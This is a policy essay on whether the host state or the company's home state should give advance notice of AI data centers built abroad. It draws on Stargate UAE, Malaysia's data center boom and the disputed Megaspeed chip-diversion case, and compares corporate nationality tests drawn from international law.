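# Which State Should Give Notice of an AI Data Center Built Abroad: Host or Home

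## AI campuses built abroad and what advance notice means

Stargate UAE is an AI data center under construction in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, will use this one. AI companies increasingly build or rent data centers outside their home countries, and other governments have reasons to want early notice of them. If states agreed to tell each other about these projects in advance, they would have to decide whether the host state, where the site is located, must give notice, or the company's home state, or both.

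The partners in Stargate UAE set out their roles in a joint announcement in May 2025, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website. The Abu Dhabi technology group G42 builds the site, OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle operate it, and the American chip designer Nvidia supplies the chips. Cabral reported in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* that G42 builds through its unit Khazna Data Centers. G42 also pays for the project, according to The Decoder.

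Engineers measure a data center's size by the electrical power it can draw. Stargate UAE is to reach 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), with a first phase of 200 MW. It is the first part of the UAE-US AI Campus, which is planned to reach up to 5 GW. A commentator in The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) points out that press reports often confuse the two, and calculates that a 1 GW data center at full load would use almost three times the electricity that all the data centers in the UAE use today.

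As of late November 2026, there was no public confirmation that the first 200 MW was running. The most specific account comes from a Khazna executive interviewed in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). He said in August that workers had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and were installing equipment inside, and that Khazna would hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year, though he has an interest in presenting the project as on schedule. The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centers using satellite images and company disclosures. Its 23 November entry, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, still lists the site as under construction with 0 MW in use. But the newest detailed image behind that entry dates from November 2025, so the 0 MW figure is weak evidence of current use, and Epoch AI's start date of 1 December 2026 is a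 projection.

Malaysia has the same kind of development spread over many sites, not all of which serve AI. In November 2026, 55 of the 117 data centers the government had approved were operating (The Business Times, *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*, 2026). The trade minister told reporters that the 117 could together draw about 23,500 MW (quoted in Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026), more than twenty times the planned size of Stargate UAE.

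Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (roughly US$30 billion) of data center and cloud investment across 86 projects in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa names the United States as the largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each. Those three sums add up to RM136 billion, more than the data center and cloud total, so they must include investment in other industries. They indicate who invests in Malaysia, but not which companies are behind its data centers. The evidence on the second point is indirect. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, told The Business Times that the builders they follow work mostly for American cloud companies such as Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. An unnamed manager in Shanghai told Mustaffa that some operators may have set aside half of their contracted electricity for Chinese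 clients.

Electricity is a major reason companies build abroad. New AI campuses in the United States can wait years for a grid connection, while in the UAE state-backed bodies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. Peng Xiao, who heads G42, a seller of this capacity, said in October that American partners come "because we are able to deliver now" (The National, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*, 2026).

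### Who does what at one site

A single data center usually involves several companies, often from different countries. The table lists seven roles with a real example of each. Some examples come from Malaysia and Saudi Arabia because the public record on Stargate UAE does not cover every role.

| Role | What it involves | Example | State it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Holds the ground and leases it out | Port Klang Free Zone, which offered land to the chip-renting firm Speedmatrix | Malaysia |
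| Builder | Puts up the buildings, power and cooling | Khazna at Stargate UAE | UAE |
| Chip owner | Holds title to the chips | Probably G42 at Stargate UAE | UAE |
| Operator | Runs the computing equipment | OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE | United States |
| Tenant | Rents space or computing power from the owner | Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, at a Saudi campus | Netherlands |
| Final user | Sends the work that the chips perform | Any customer of OpenAI's services | Potentially any state |
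| Chip exporter | Ships the chips to the site | Nvidia | United States |

Several rows in the table are less certain than they look. Epoch AI lists G42 only as the likely owner of the chips, and notes that reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both acquire them. "Operator" is also ambiguous, because it could mean OpenAI and Oracle, which are to run the computing cluster, or whoever runs the building, its cooling and its power supply. At the Saudi campus, in Neom's Oxagon district, DataVolt will own and operate the site, while Nebius has signed a preliminary deal for up to 50 MW inside it, as EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reported. If a treaty required states to name "the operator" without defining the term, one official could name DataVolt and another could name Nebius.

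The company that commissions a campus and the contractor that builds it can also come from different countries. ALEC, a contractor whose parent is Dubai's state investment company, put up structures for the first 200 MW, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW*. If Khazna had hired a Korean or Chinese contractor instead, the builder would have come from a third country without changing who ran the chips.

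Speedmatrix, the most complicated case, is a Malaysian affiliate of Singapore-based Megaspeed International. Malaysia's trade ministry describes it as a tenant that imports its own servers and AI chips, so different firms own the building and the chips. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. Malaysia's prime minister said on 13 November that there was no indication that such chips had left Malaysia. Whatever the investigators find, a report that named only the landlord would have omitted Speedmatrix.

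### The terms

The *host state* is the state where the data center is or will be located. For Stargate UAE, that is the UAE, regardless of who owns the chips.

The *home state* is the state to which the company behind the project belongs, whether by incorporation, headquarters, ultimate parent (the company at the top of a chain of ownership) or control. These tests can give different answers for the same company. If OpenAI counts as the company behind Stargate UAE, the home state is the United States. If G42 does, the UAE is both host and home. A country can also be the host for one project and the home state for another. UAE entities have committed to invest in data centers in the United States, and the United States is the host for those projects.

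The *supplier state* is the state whose export law governs the AI chips at the site. For Nvidia's chips in Abu Dhabi or Johor, this is the United States. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, with an exemption for qualifying American firms.

*Advance notice* is a state's report to other states, or to a body set up by treaty, about a planned data center before it operates. It gives the recipients no right to veto the project. A *declaration* is a state's formal report of facilities or equipment that already exist, usually repeated at intervals. In Malaysia, for example, a declaration in November 2026 would have listed the 55 operating data centers, while advance notices would have covered the other 62, or only those that were large enough and meant for AI.

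A *party* to a treaty is a state that has accepted it and is therefore bound by it. Any other state is a *non-party*. If the UAE joined a treaty on advance notice and the United States did not, the UAE could owe other parties a report on Stargate UAE. The United States would owe nothing, even though an American company was going to run the chips.

*Jurisdiction* is a state's legal power to make and enforce rules for a place, a person or a company. Malaysia used its jurisdiction in November 2026, when its trade ministry had the national investment authority instruct data center operators not to host or serve Megaspeed and six related firms, which the United States had just blacklisted. The United States can order OpenAI to hand over documents because it is an American company, but it cannot send an inspector into a building in Abu Dhabi without the UAE's consent.

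*Control* is the actual power to decide what happens at a site or in a company, whoever holds legal title. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A tenant can control what a cluster computes without owning any part of the building.

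### Why other states would want notice beforehand

One reason advance notice matters is the amount of computing involved. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would have the computing power of about 253,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, and that the full gigawatt would equal about 2 million. A government may regard capacity on that scale as a military matter, a commercial one or a safety risk. In each case, it can do more if it learns of the project while contracts and designs can still change than if it learns after the chips are running. It can ask who will use the site, or offer or refuse cooperation.

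Notice would also give investigators an expected number of chips to compare with what they find. Malaysia's trade ministry is now working with customs officers to find out whether chips left the country, and it has had to stress that its earlier visits to Speedmatrix were routine and cleared nobody. An earlier report of how many chips were due at which address would have given both governments a starting figure, but it would not have prevented diversion, and a dishonest importer could have given false figures to the official who wrote it.

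Plans also change without announcement. In September 2026, six people told Reuters that the UAE was reworking the 5 GW campus after Iranian attacks, probably into a network of sites around the country, some of them underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Other governments trying to determine which account was right had to weigh anonymous sources against a company statement.

Satellites and journalists already largely do this job for a site's existence and rough size, but they do worse on other details. In its entry, Epoch AI names only a likely chip owner, relies on a single detailed image, and infers the start date from how quickly a similar building in Ajman, another emirate, was going up.

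The more serious objection is that a host state would hesitate, for security reasons, to circulate a site's coordinates. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map that purported to show the location of Stargate UAE. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site, whose location had not been publicly known until then, is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. But Iran produced its map without the help of a treaty, so the objection is a stronger reason to restrict who may read a notice than to give no notice at all.

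A minimal notice would need six entries: place, power, chips, owner, operator and date. Filled in from public sources, the one for Stargate UAE might look like this:

- Place: Abu Dhabi.
- Power: 1,000 MW, of which 200 MW in the first phase.
- Chips: Nvidia GB300 systems, number unpublished.
- Owner: G42, through Khazna, for the buildings; probably G42 for the chips.
- Operator: OpenAI and Oracle.
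- Date: 2026 for the first phase; around January 2028 for the whole, on Epoch AI's estimate.

An official could write most of that in an afternoon. A government's knowledge would add most to the public record on the number of chips and their legal owner, which are also the details a company is most likely to treat as confidential. The burden does not look heavy, since Malaysia is drafting a disclosure law that would cover operators, locations, electricity consumption and counts of imported chips.

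### The legal position in December 2026

As of December 2026, no publicly known agreement in force requires a state to tell other states about an AI data center before it starts operating. Two governments may have privately agreed to do so, since governments don't publish every bilateral agreement.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the company developed the project "in close coordination with the U.S. government". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the campus builds on the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a framework between the two governments. The two governments most likely to owe notice therefore both knew of the project before the public did. Neither OpenAI's text nor the partners' joint announcement mentions a duty to inform anyone else. The partnership may require the two governments to share information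 with each other, but it gives other states, such as India or France, no claim to that information.

The closest general rule on advance notice comes from environmental law. The Espoo Convention of 1991, whose parties are mostly European, requires a state to notify its neighbours of certain listed projects that are likely to cause significant harm across a border. The list includes large thermal power stations, so it could cover a gas plant built to power a data center, but it does not include data centers themselves. Neither the UAE nor Malaysia is a party. Malaysia's planned law would give information to the Malaysian government, and American chip licensing gives information to the US government, but neither government has a duty to pass it on to other states.

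## Which state counts as the home state

If a treaty puts the duty of advance notice on the home state, officials need a rule for identifying that state. The usual tests are place of incorporation, headquarters, ultimate parent and effective control. For data centers, a fifth option is to use the main tenant's nationality instead of the owner's.

### Place of incorporation

A company's place of incorporation is the country where it was legally formed. An official can usually prove it quickly with an extract from that country's register of companies, which almost always names a single state. The test's weakness is that founders choose where to incorporate. They can form a new company in another country within days, have it sign the lease and buy the chips, and so change the home state while the same people keep running the project.

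The leading judgment on corporate nationality is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). Barcelona Traction was a holding company incorporated in Toronto in 1911, with subsidiaries that supplied electricity in Catalonia. In 1948 a Spanish court declared it bankrupt over unpaid bond interest, and trustees later sold the Spanish business to a new company. Belgium sued Spain, arguing that Belgians owned most of the shares, which Spain disputed. The court rejected Belgium's claim. A state's right to take up the case of one of its companies against another state is called diplomatic protection. The court held that this right belongs to the state where the company was incorporated and has its registered office, which in this case was Canada. Belgium had no claim of its own merely because harm to the company had also hurt its shareholders.

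The judgment supports a pure incorporation test less than its reputation suggests. Barcelona Traction had kept its office, accounts and share registers in Canada for more than fifty years, and the International Court of Justice relied on those links as well as on the company's incorporation there. The court did not have to rule on a company with only a postal address in its state of incorporation. Its rule also concerns who may bring a claim, and states drafting a treaty on notices can choose a different one. The judges also accepted that lifting the corporate veil, or looking behind a company's separate legal identity, is sometimes justified, including to stop people from evading legal obligations.

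The case also shows that a company's place of incorporation may not reveal who makes its decisions. According to Belgium, the real owners held their interest through two Belgian companies, Sidro and Sofina. For some years, American nominees held large blocks of the company's shares to protect the shares in case Belgium was invaded. An official who looked up the company in Toronto would have found that it was Canadian, and one who also checked the shareholder list might have found Americans.

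The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts rules for states, later proposed an exception. A company would belong to another state if foreign nationals controlled it, it did no substantial business where it was incorporated, and its management and financial control were both in that other state. *Effective Control* (2023), a discussion paper from the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-seabed mining, notes that the Commission cited no state practice for the exception and never defined "control". The exception would also apply to few data center companies, because a local subsidiary that runs thousands of servers does substantial business where it is incorporated. It would keep its local nationality even if its management were entirely foreign.

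### Headquarters and ultimate parent

Under a headquarters test, the home state is the one from which senior managers run the company. The evidence is where the board meets, where the chief executive and finance staff work, and where the company pays tax as a resident. Moving a headquarters costs more than registering a new company, because people have to relocate or at least fly to meetings. American export rules for AI chips use a test of this kind. Drafters of a headquarters test have to specify whose headquarters counts, because a subsidiary can have its own office and directors. If officials look only at the subsidiary, the test gives the same result as one based on place of incorporation.

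An ultimate parent test avoids that problem by tracing share ownership upward to a company that no other company owns. The evidence is share registers and, for large groups, consolidated accounts. A group can change the result by selling shares, placing a holding company at the top, or dividing ownership so that no one has a majority.

MSFusion, a Malaysian company that the United States blacklisted together with Megaspeed in November 2026, shows how quickly a company's home state can change. Megaspeed listed it as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024. By 2026 its only shareholder was WFCT Cayman Holdings, according to company filings reported in The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). Lowyat.NET's *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* reports that MSFusion has since denied any equity relationship with Megaspeed,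 and the filing is consistent with that denial. The change may have been an ordinary sale. But an official would have traced the shares to Singapore in 2024 and to the Cayman Islands two years later, and would then have had to find out who owns the Cayman company.

Even a correctly identified parent company may decide very little, and the share register does not show how much it decides. The International Seabed Authority quotes a British judge, Lord Briggs, who describes a range from parents that passively invest in subsidiaries that run their own businesses to parents that manage the whole group as a single enterprise and ignore the legal boundaries inside it.

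### Effective control and the deep-seabed rules

Under a control test, the home state depends on who can give orders. The closest treaty model comes from deep-seabed mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a sponsoring state, which takes responsibility for making the company follow the rules. Annex III, Article 4 requires the company's state of nationality to sponsor it. If another state party or its nationals "effectively control" the company, that state must sponsor it too. In the simplest example, from slides in the International Seabed Authority's *Effective Control Working Group* (2025), a national of State A controls a company with the nationality of State B, so both states must sponsor it.

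The convention does not define effective control, and lawyers have read the phrase in two ways. On the economic reading, the controlling state is where the company's ultimate economic controller is based. On the regulatory reading, it is the state that regulates the company. The Seabed Authority's 2023 paper relied mainly on the case of the *Virginia G*, a ship that flew Panama's flag and had Spanish owners. The judges examined only whether Panama had suitable rules and inspections, and gave no weight to the owners. If drafters applied that approach to data centers, the state that registers a company would nearly always count as its controller too, so there would rarely be a second home state. The 2025 slides give a good argument against the regulatory reading. The article covers control by a state's *nationals*, and private persons have no regulatory powers, so effective control must mean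 something other than regulation.

In July 2026 two governments tried to get past the deadlock. Netherlands and Canada's *Introductory Note to Standard on Effective Control of an applicant or Contractor* (2026) describes the earlier readings as unhelpful and proposes a "factual approach": whose instructions can actually determine how the company operates? Their draft rule, Netherlands and Canada's *Standard on Effective Control of an applicant or Contractor* (2026), lists the evidence an applicant would hand over:

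- contracts and licences between the company and anyone who might control it;
- its articles of association, its shareholder register and details of every company or state in the chain of ownership;
- voting rights, and debt that the lender can convert into voting shares.

A shareholder with a small stake could count as the controller if its shares carry extra votes. A bank that only lends money would rarely count. Informal influence would matter only where it amounts in substance to a legal right. Economic dependence or simple use of the company's assets would not be enough. The draft would allow only one effective controller at a time. It leaves the Authority's member states to decide the large question of how far to take account of a parent company above the controller.

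A company can change the result of a control test by rewriting a shareholder or loan agreement, neither of which has to appear in a public register. But the change has to be real, so a founder who moves control on paper to a friendly investor in another country also gives that investor the power to overrule him.

The seabed regime also produced the best-known warning about firms choosing a home state for its lighter regulation. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) considered whether developing countries should have lighter duties as sponsors. It concluded in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) that the general duties apply equally to all sponsoring states. It warned that otherwise companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poorer ones in the hope of lighter regulation,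 and the spread of sponsoring states "of convenience" would undermine environmental and safety standards. For data centers, equal duties would work among parties to a treaty, but a firm could still incorporate in a non-party, where it would face no notice duty.

That option hardly exists on the seabed, because a mining company needs a state to sponsor it before it can get a contract. The Chamber noted that no state has to sponsor anyone. If a controlling state refuses, the application fails, so the company has a strong reason to produce the evidence and persuade its government. Under a pure notice treaty, a data center company would not need its home state's report to build, so it would have no such reason to identify its controller unless national law required it to.

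### The main tenant

Under a test based on the main tenant, the home state is that of whoever has rented the most capacity, regardless of who owns the site. The evidence is in leases, cloud contracts and electricity reservations. Of the five tests, it comes closest to identifying who will use the computing power. It is also the easiest to defeat, because a tenant can split its lease among affiliates or rent through an intermediary. A site may also have no tenant yet when notice is due.

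The definition of "home state" matters in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centers. Industry and government sources told Mustaffa that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, leases an estimated 90 per cent of computing capacity there. A person familiar with DayOne, a large operator, said that TikTok accounts for less than 40 per cent of the company's 2.3 GW of customer bookings and uses the space for ordinary processors, not AI chips. Both figures could be right, because the first covers computing capacity across Johor and the second covers one operator's bookings. But if a treaty defined the home state only by the "main tenant", China could be the home state for a building that contains no AI chips. Drafters would have to specify a share of AI computing power and say whether booked capacity counts.

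### The tests applied to Stargate UAE

The table applies each test to G42, the builder, and to OpenAI, which is to operate the site with Oracle. The last column covers a hypothetical case in which OpenAI forms a UAE subsidiary to sign the contracts and run the computing equipment.

| Test | G42 | OpenAI | Hypothetical UAE subsidiary of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | UAE | United States | UAE |
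| Headquarters | UAE | United States | UAE, or United States if the group's head office counts |
| Ultimate parent | UAE | United States | United States |
| Effective control | UAE | United States | United States |
| Main tenant | Not relevant, since G42 is the landlord | United States | UAE, or United States if officials look through to the tenant's parent |

Oracle would give the same results as OpenAI. If OpenAI turns out to rent its capacity through Oracle, the main tenant is still American.

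For the real companies, the home state depends only on which company is tested, regardless of the test, so a treaty would have to say which company the test applies to. Negotiators could do most of that by applying the test separately to the owner of the chips and to the operator of the computing equipment.

The choice of test starts to matter in the last column. Under an incorporation test, OpenAI could stop the United States from counting as the home state with one inexpensive registration in Abu Dhabi, but the United States would still count under the parent and control tests.

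### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Megaspeed is a harder case because the tests give different results for real companies and some of the facts are in dispute. Its chain of ownership is fairly clear. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian firm that imported the chips, belongs to Megaspeed International in Singapore, which belongs to another Singapore company, Swiftdata. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, traces Megaspeed to an offshore unit created in 2023 by 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed has ties to China.

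In 2024, Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, lent money to Megaspeed through Speedmatrix. The Business Times lists the collateral as Speedmatrix's IT equipment and intellectual property, but a Reuters story carried by bdnews24, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), cites a Financial Times report that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business. The Reuters story adds that Speedmatrix had assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit (US$2.14 billion) at the end of 2024.

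The central allegation, which the New York Times reported in November 2026, is that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center belonging to YTL, a Malaysian group. Alibaba could have used the chips remotely without bringing them into China. Separately, US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

Official findings are narrower than either claim. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four related firms on its Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive American goods. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, the US government determined that the firms were acting against American national security or foreign policy interests. The department also cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips. These are administrative judgments about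 risk, and no court has found that any chips were diverted. A week earlier, the Commerce and Justice departments had promised to act on any criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Malaysia's customs inquiry was still open in late November.

All the companies reject the accusations. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and it has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and count its chips. YTL called reports that its data centers helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and said it supplied only space, power, cooling and connectivity. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous," saying Apex had never diverted restricted chips. That reply does not address the New York Times allegation, which is about using chips remotely rather than moving them.

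An incorporation test makes Malaysia the home state of Speedmatrix. Malaysia is also the host, so a treaty with that test would produce no second report. An ultimate parent test leads at least to Swiftdata, in Singapore. A main tenant test makes Malaysia the home state if the official treats Speedmatrix, which rents the space, as the tenant. If the official looks for the customer behind Speedmatrix, and the New York Times is right, the home state is China.

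The result of the control test depends on the terms of the loan. Under the Dutch and Canadian draft, neither Alibaba's use of the chips, even if proven, nor Speedmatrix's dependence on Alibaba's money would by itself amount to control. China would become the second home state only if the loan agreement gave Apex the power to direct how Speedmatrix operates. The public reports describe the collateral but not any such power, so on present evidence Singapore is the home state under the control test.

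Even the simplest test caused confusion in this case. The American list put PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that it had no record of the firm as a Malaysian entity, and The Business Times identified it as Indonesian.

### Whether a control test can work in time

Critics of a control test can object that control can take years to determine. American investigators have been looking into Megaspeed for two years and have not publicly said who controlled its chips. The Seabed Authority's legal commission first took up the meaning of effective control in 2014, and governments were still circulating drafts in 2026. Advance notice cannot wait that long, and a government that preferred to stay silent could truthfully say it was still examining the shareholder agreements.

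International aviation suggests that states can use an ownership and control test without agreeing on its exact meaning. Since 1946 many agreements on air routes have allowed a state to nominate only airlines that it or its nationals "substantially own and effectively control". As the International Seabed Authority points out, most of these agreements leave the phrase undefined and governments interpret it differently, but they have kept using it, including in the 2020 agreement between the United States and Britain. A group of African states made the test more precise by requiring a simple majority of the shares together with control through the board and executive management. An official could apply that rule from documents within days. However, a company could avoid it by keeping the relevant shareholding just short of a majority, so a treaty would have to treat majority ownership as a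 presumption that other evidence can overturn.

The better answer is to bind two home states, as the seabed rules do. The state of incorporation would report by a fixed date, based on a register extract, without waiting for anyone to settle the question of control. The controlling state would have to make its own report once it knew, or should have known, of its link to the project. Uncertainty about control would then delay only the second report. An agreement would also have to settle how the two states share the work, so that neither waits for the other.

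The judges in *Barcelona Traction* worried about the practical difficulties of letting several states bring claims for the same company. A government that has settled with one state may then face a new demand for compensation from another. By contrast, a second notice about the same data center only requires its recipients to spend some time comparing two documents.

A fairer objection is that the controlling state may not know what its companies are doing. Singapore's officials can read its own register, but they may never learn of a loan or voting agreement signed abroad. The 2011 ITLOS opinion suggests a sensible standard for such cases. It described the sponsoring state's duty as one of "due diligence", meaning that the state must do its utmost to make the company comply but is not automatically liable if the company doesn't. A controlling state could meet its duty by requiring its companies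 to report foreign projects and checking their answers. It would be in breach if it had no such law, but not merely because one company lied.

States can also avoid some of the argument by reporting the evidence without deciding who is in control. Corporate filings show Apex's security interest in Speedmatrix, so Malaysia could have named Apex as a secured lender in a notice. Singapore could have named Swiftdata as the parent. Neither government would have had to decide whether Alibaba was in charge.

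## The case for making the host state notify

If the duty to notify falls on the state where the data center stands, nobody has to settle the company's nationality first. The argument for that choice has four premises:

1. The host learns of a project early, because the developer needs land, permits and a grid connection there.
2. Only the host can admit inspectors.
3. Officials of other states need the host's consent before they can act on its soil.
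4. Every site lies in the territory of exactly one state, so it is always clear who has to report.

If all four are true, the host can write a notice without tracing shareholders, and other governments cannot check the site without the host's help. The argument also requires that a host that knows about a project be willing to report it, a premise its supporters may leave unstated.

### What the host can see

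A developer cannot easily hide a large data center from the host government. It has to buy or lease land, get building permission and ask a utility for power, often long before the first chips arrive. Each step creates a record with an address, a date or a number of megawatts.

Other governments can find the biggest sites too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make informed guesses about detection in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the American research group Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They judge that sites with the computing power of more than 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide. They think intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. But satellites can only photograph sites where construction has started, so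 the host's advantage is greatest for projects still being planned, which are the ones advance notice is meant to cover.

The host state knows a lot about a data center's land and power, but it knows less the closer a question gets to who is using the chips.

| Entry in a notice | Where the host's officials would look | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Planning permission, land register | Very little |
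| Power | Request for a grid connection | Capacity that the developer reserves but never uses |
| Owner of the building | Land register, investment approval | The people behind a holding company |
| Chips | Customs declarations | Chips that arrive after the notice |
| Operator and tenants | The landlord's contracts | Tenants who sign later |
| Final users | The tenant's own records | Nearly everything, unless the tenant has to answer |

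Even the power entry can mislead, because developers may reserve more electricity than they need. Malaysia plans to charge them for what they don't use. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that an operator that books 100 MW and uses 50 MW would still pay for the rest, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). This would encourage developers to reserve only what they expect to use, which would make the host's figures more reliable.

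Officials also cannot work out the number of chips from the power supply. The Vanguard USA cites an argument by the technology site Tom's Hardware that doing so from electricity use alone is "virtually impossible". Epoch AI's estimate for the first phase of Stargate UAE is equivalent to about 1,265 H100s per megawatt, but that figure depends on the Nvidia systems planned there. Older AI chips would provide fewer H100-equivalents for the same power, and ordinary processors would provide almost none.

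### Malaysia's permit rule and disclosure plan

Malaysia shows that a host can know where its data centers are without knowing what is inside them. The country requires no permit to import AI chips, as its trade ministry (MITI) confirmed in a statement reported in The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Its permit rule applies when chips leave the country or pass through it.

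That rule took effect on 14 July 2025, the date of MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025). The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) covered the announcement that day. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* dates the rule to July 2026, but The Jakarta Post, which carried the same story, gives July 2025.

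The directive is also narrower than the announcement. According to The Star, the ministry said all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit. Under the directive, an exporter must notify the ministry at least 30 days in advance if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use the chips in a "restricted activity". That term covers work on weapons of mass destruction and dealings with people engaged in it. The ministry then decides whether the exporter may apply for a permit.

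The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, points out that this leaves the status of ordinary commercial exports unclear, including exports to Chinese technology companies. It adds that the directive also covers non-American chips. The directive applies to any data center chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and to some weaker ones. TPP is the measure of computing power in American export rules, and an H100 scores more than three times that threshold. In November 2026 the ministry again described the permit as a general requirement for high-performance American chips, so it reads the rule broadly. Whether the rule is read broadly or narrowly, it does not provide a count of the chips that enter Malaysia and stay there.

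The disclosure plan of November 2026 would help fill that gap. Companies that apply to build a data center would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on) they bring in, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported. They would also have to disclose electricity consumption. Because the plan covers unbuilt projects, it would give the Malaysian government much of what it needs to write an advance notice.

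Johari later said that the plan would cover only GPUs subject to American export controls, so operators would not have to declare a cluster made entirely of other chips. He did not say whether they would have to give chip models and serial numbers. The plan is not yet law, and the Digital Ministry expects to put a data center bill before Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it.

The largest gap concerns users. Johari told The Star in a written reply that his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers based in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper, in comments The Straits Times carried, that this was understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information and most had promised their clients confidentiality.

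Tan added that the problem is worse at colocation sites, where the landlord supplies the building, power and cooling and the tenants bring their own servers. The landlord knows who signed the lease but may not know who logs in to the machines. Speedmatrix was such a tenant. Its customers could have been in another country, and no electricity meter or building permit would have recorded them.

Tenants can also change between the notice and the opening. Bridge Data Centres, an operator in Malaysia, told lenders in February 2026 that it had reassigned 68.4 MW once earmarked for Megaspeed to the cloud company Zenlayer. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* attributes this to Bloomberg. A notice filed while Megaspeed held the reservation would have named the wrong user, so a treaty would need to require the notifying state to update its notice.

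Malaysia could close most of these gaps by changing its law. A host state can order every landlord and tenant on its territory to answer questions, and Malaysia's planned law would begin to do this. But a host state can't compel answers from the tenant's foreign customers, who may rent computing power and resell it to someone else.

It is harder to legislate for a host state's willingness to give notice. Data centers made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. On 10 November Johari said the ministry had seen no evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law, and two days later he said there were no plans to investigate it. Yet a year earlier the New York Times had reported, from trade records, that the firm received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025. The ministry announced its customs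 inquiry only on 13 November.

Johari said he could not see which law to use against a company that bought GPUs for its own data centers, and the ministry does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. A treaty requiring host states to notify would change that, because Malaysia would breach its own obligation if it failed to report a large cluster. Malaysia would still have a commercial reason to ask few questions, so a duty on the host alone works only if someone else can check its reports.

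### Inspectors and consent

International law supports the premise about consent. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule or an agreement permits it. The court also left states wide freedom to apply their own laws to events abroad.

The investigation of Megaspeed followed the rule on consent. In June 2025 American agents visited the company in Singapore together with Singaporean law enforcement officers, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*. They carried out an "end-use check", a visit to verify that a buyer is using goods as it promised, and interviewed the chief executive. Singapore's cooperation made the visit possible without a treaty on data centers.

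Only the host can admit foreign officials as inspectors, but a private company can send its own staff if the customer agrees. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that Nvidia had inspected it, as had American and Malaysian officials. It cited those visits as evidence that it had done nothing wrong, but the Malaysian ministry later denied having cleared it. An inspection right is of little use unless the treaty specifies which rooms inspectors may enter and what they may count.

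Because the host controls access to the site, an agreement with inspections has to bind it. But that doesn't mean the host should write the notice, since the home state could file it and the host could admit the inspectors. Supporters of a reporting duty on the host therefore have to rely mainly on its early knowledge and on the certainty about whose territory the data center is on.

### One site, one territory

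The host rule does provide that certainty for an ordinary building, and this is its best feature. An official can identify the host state with a map, while applying the control test to Megaspeed required a loan agreement that nobody outside the companies has published. If the UAE split its 5 GW campus into a network of sites, as Reuters' sources expect, it would still be the host of every one.

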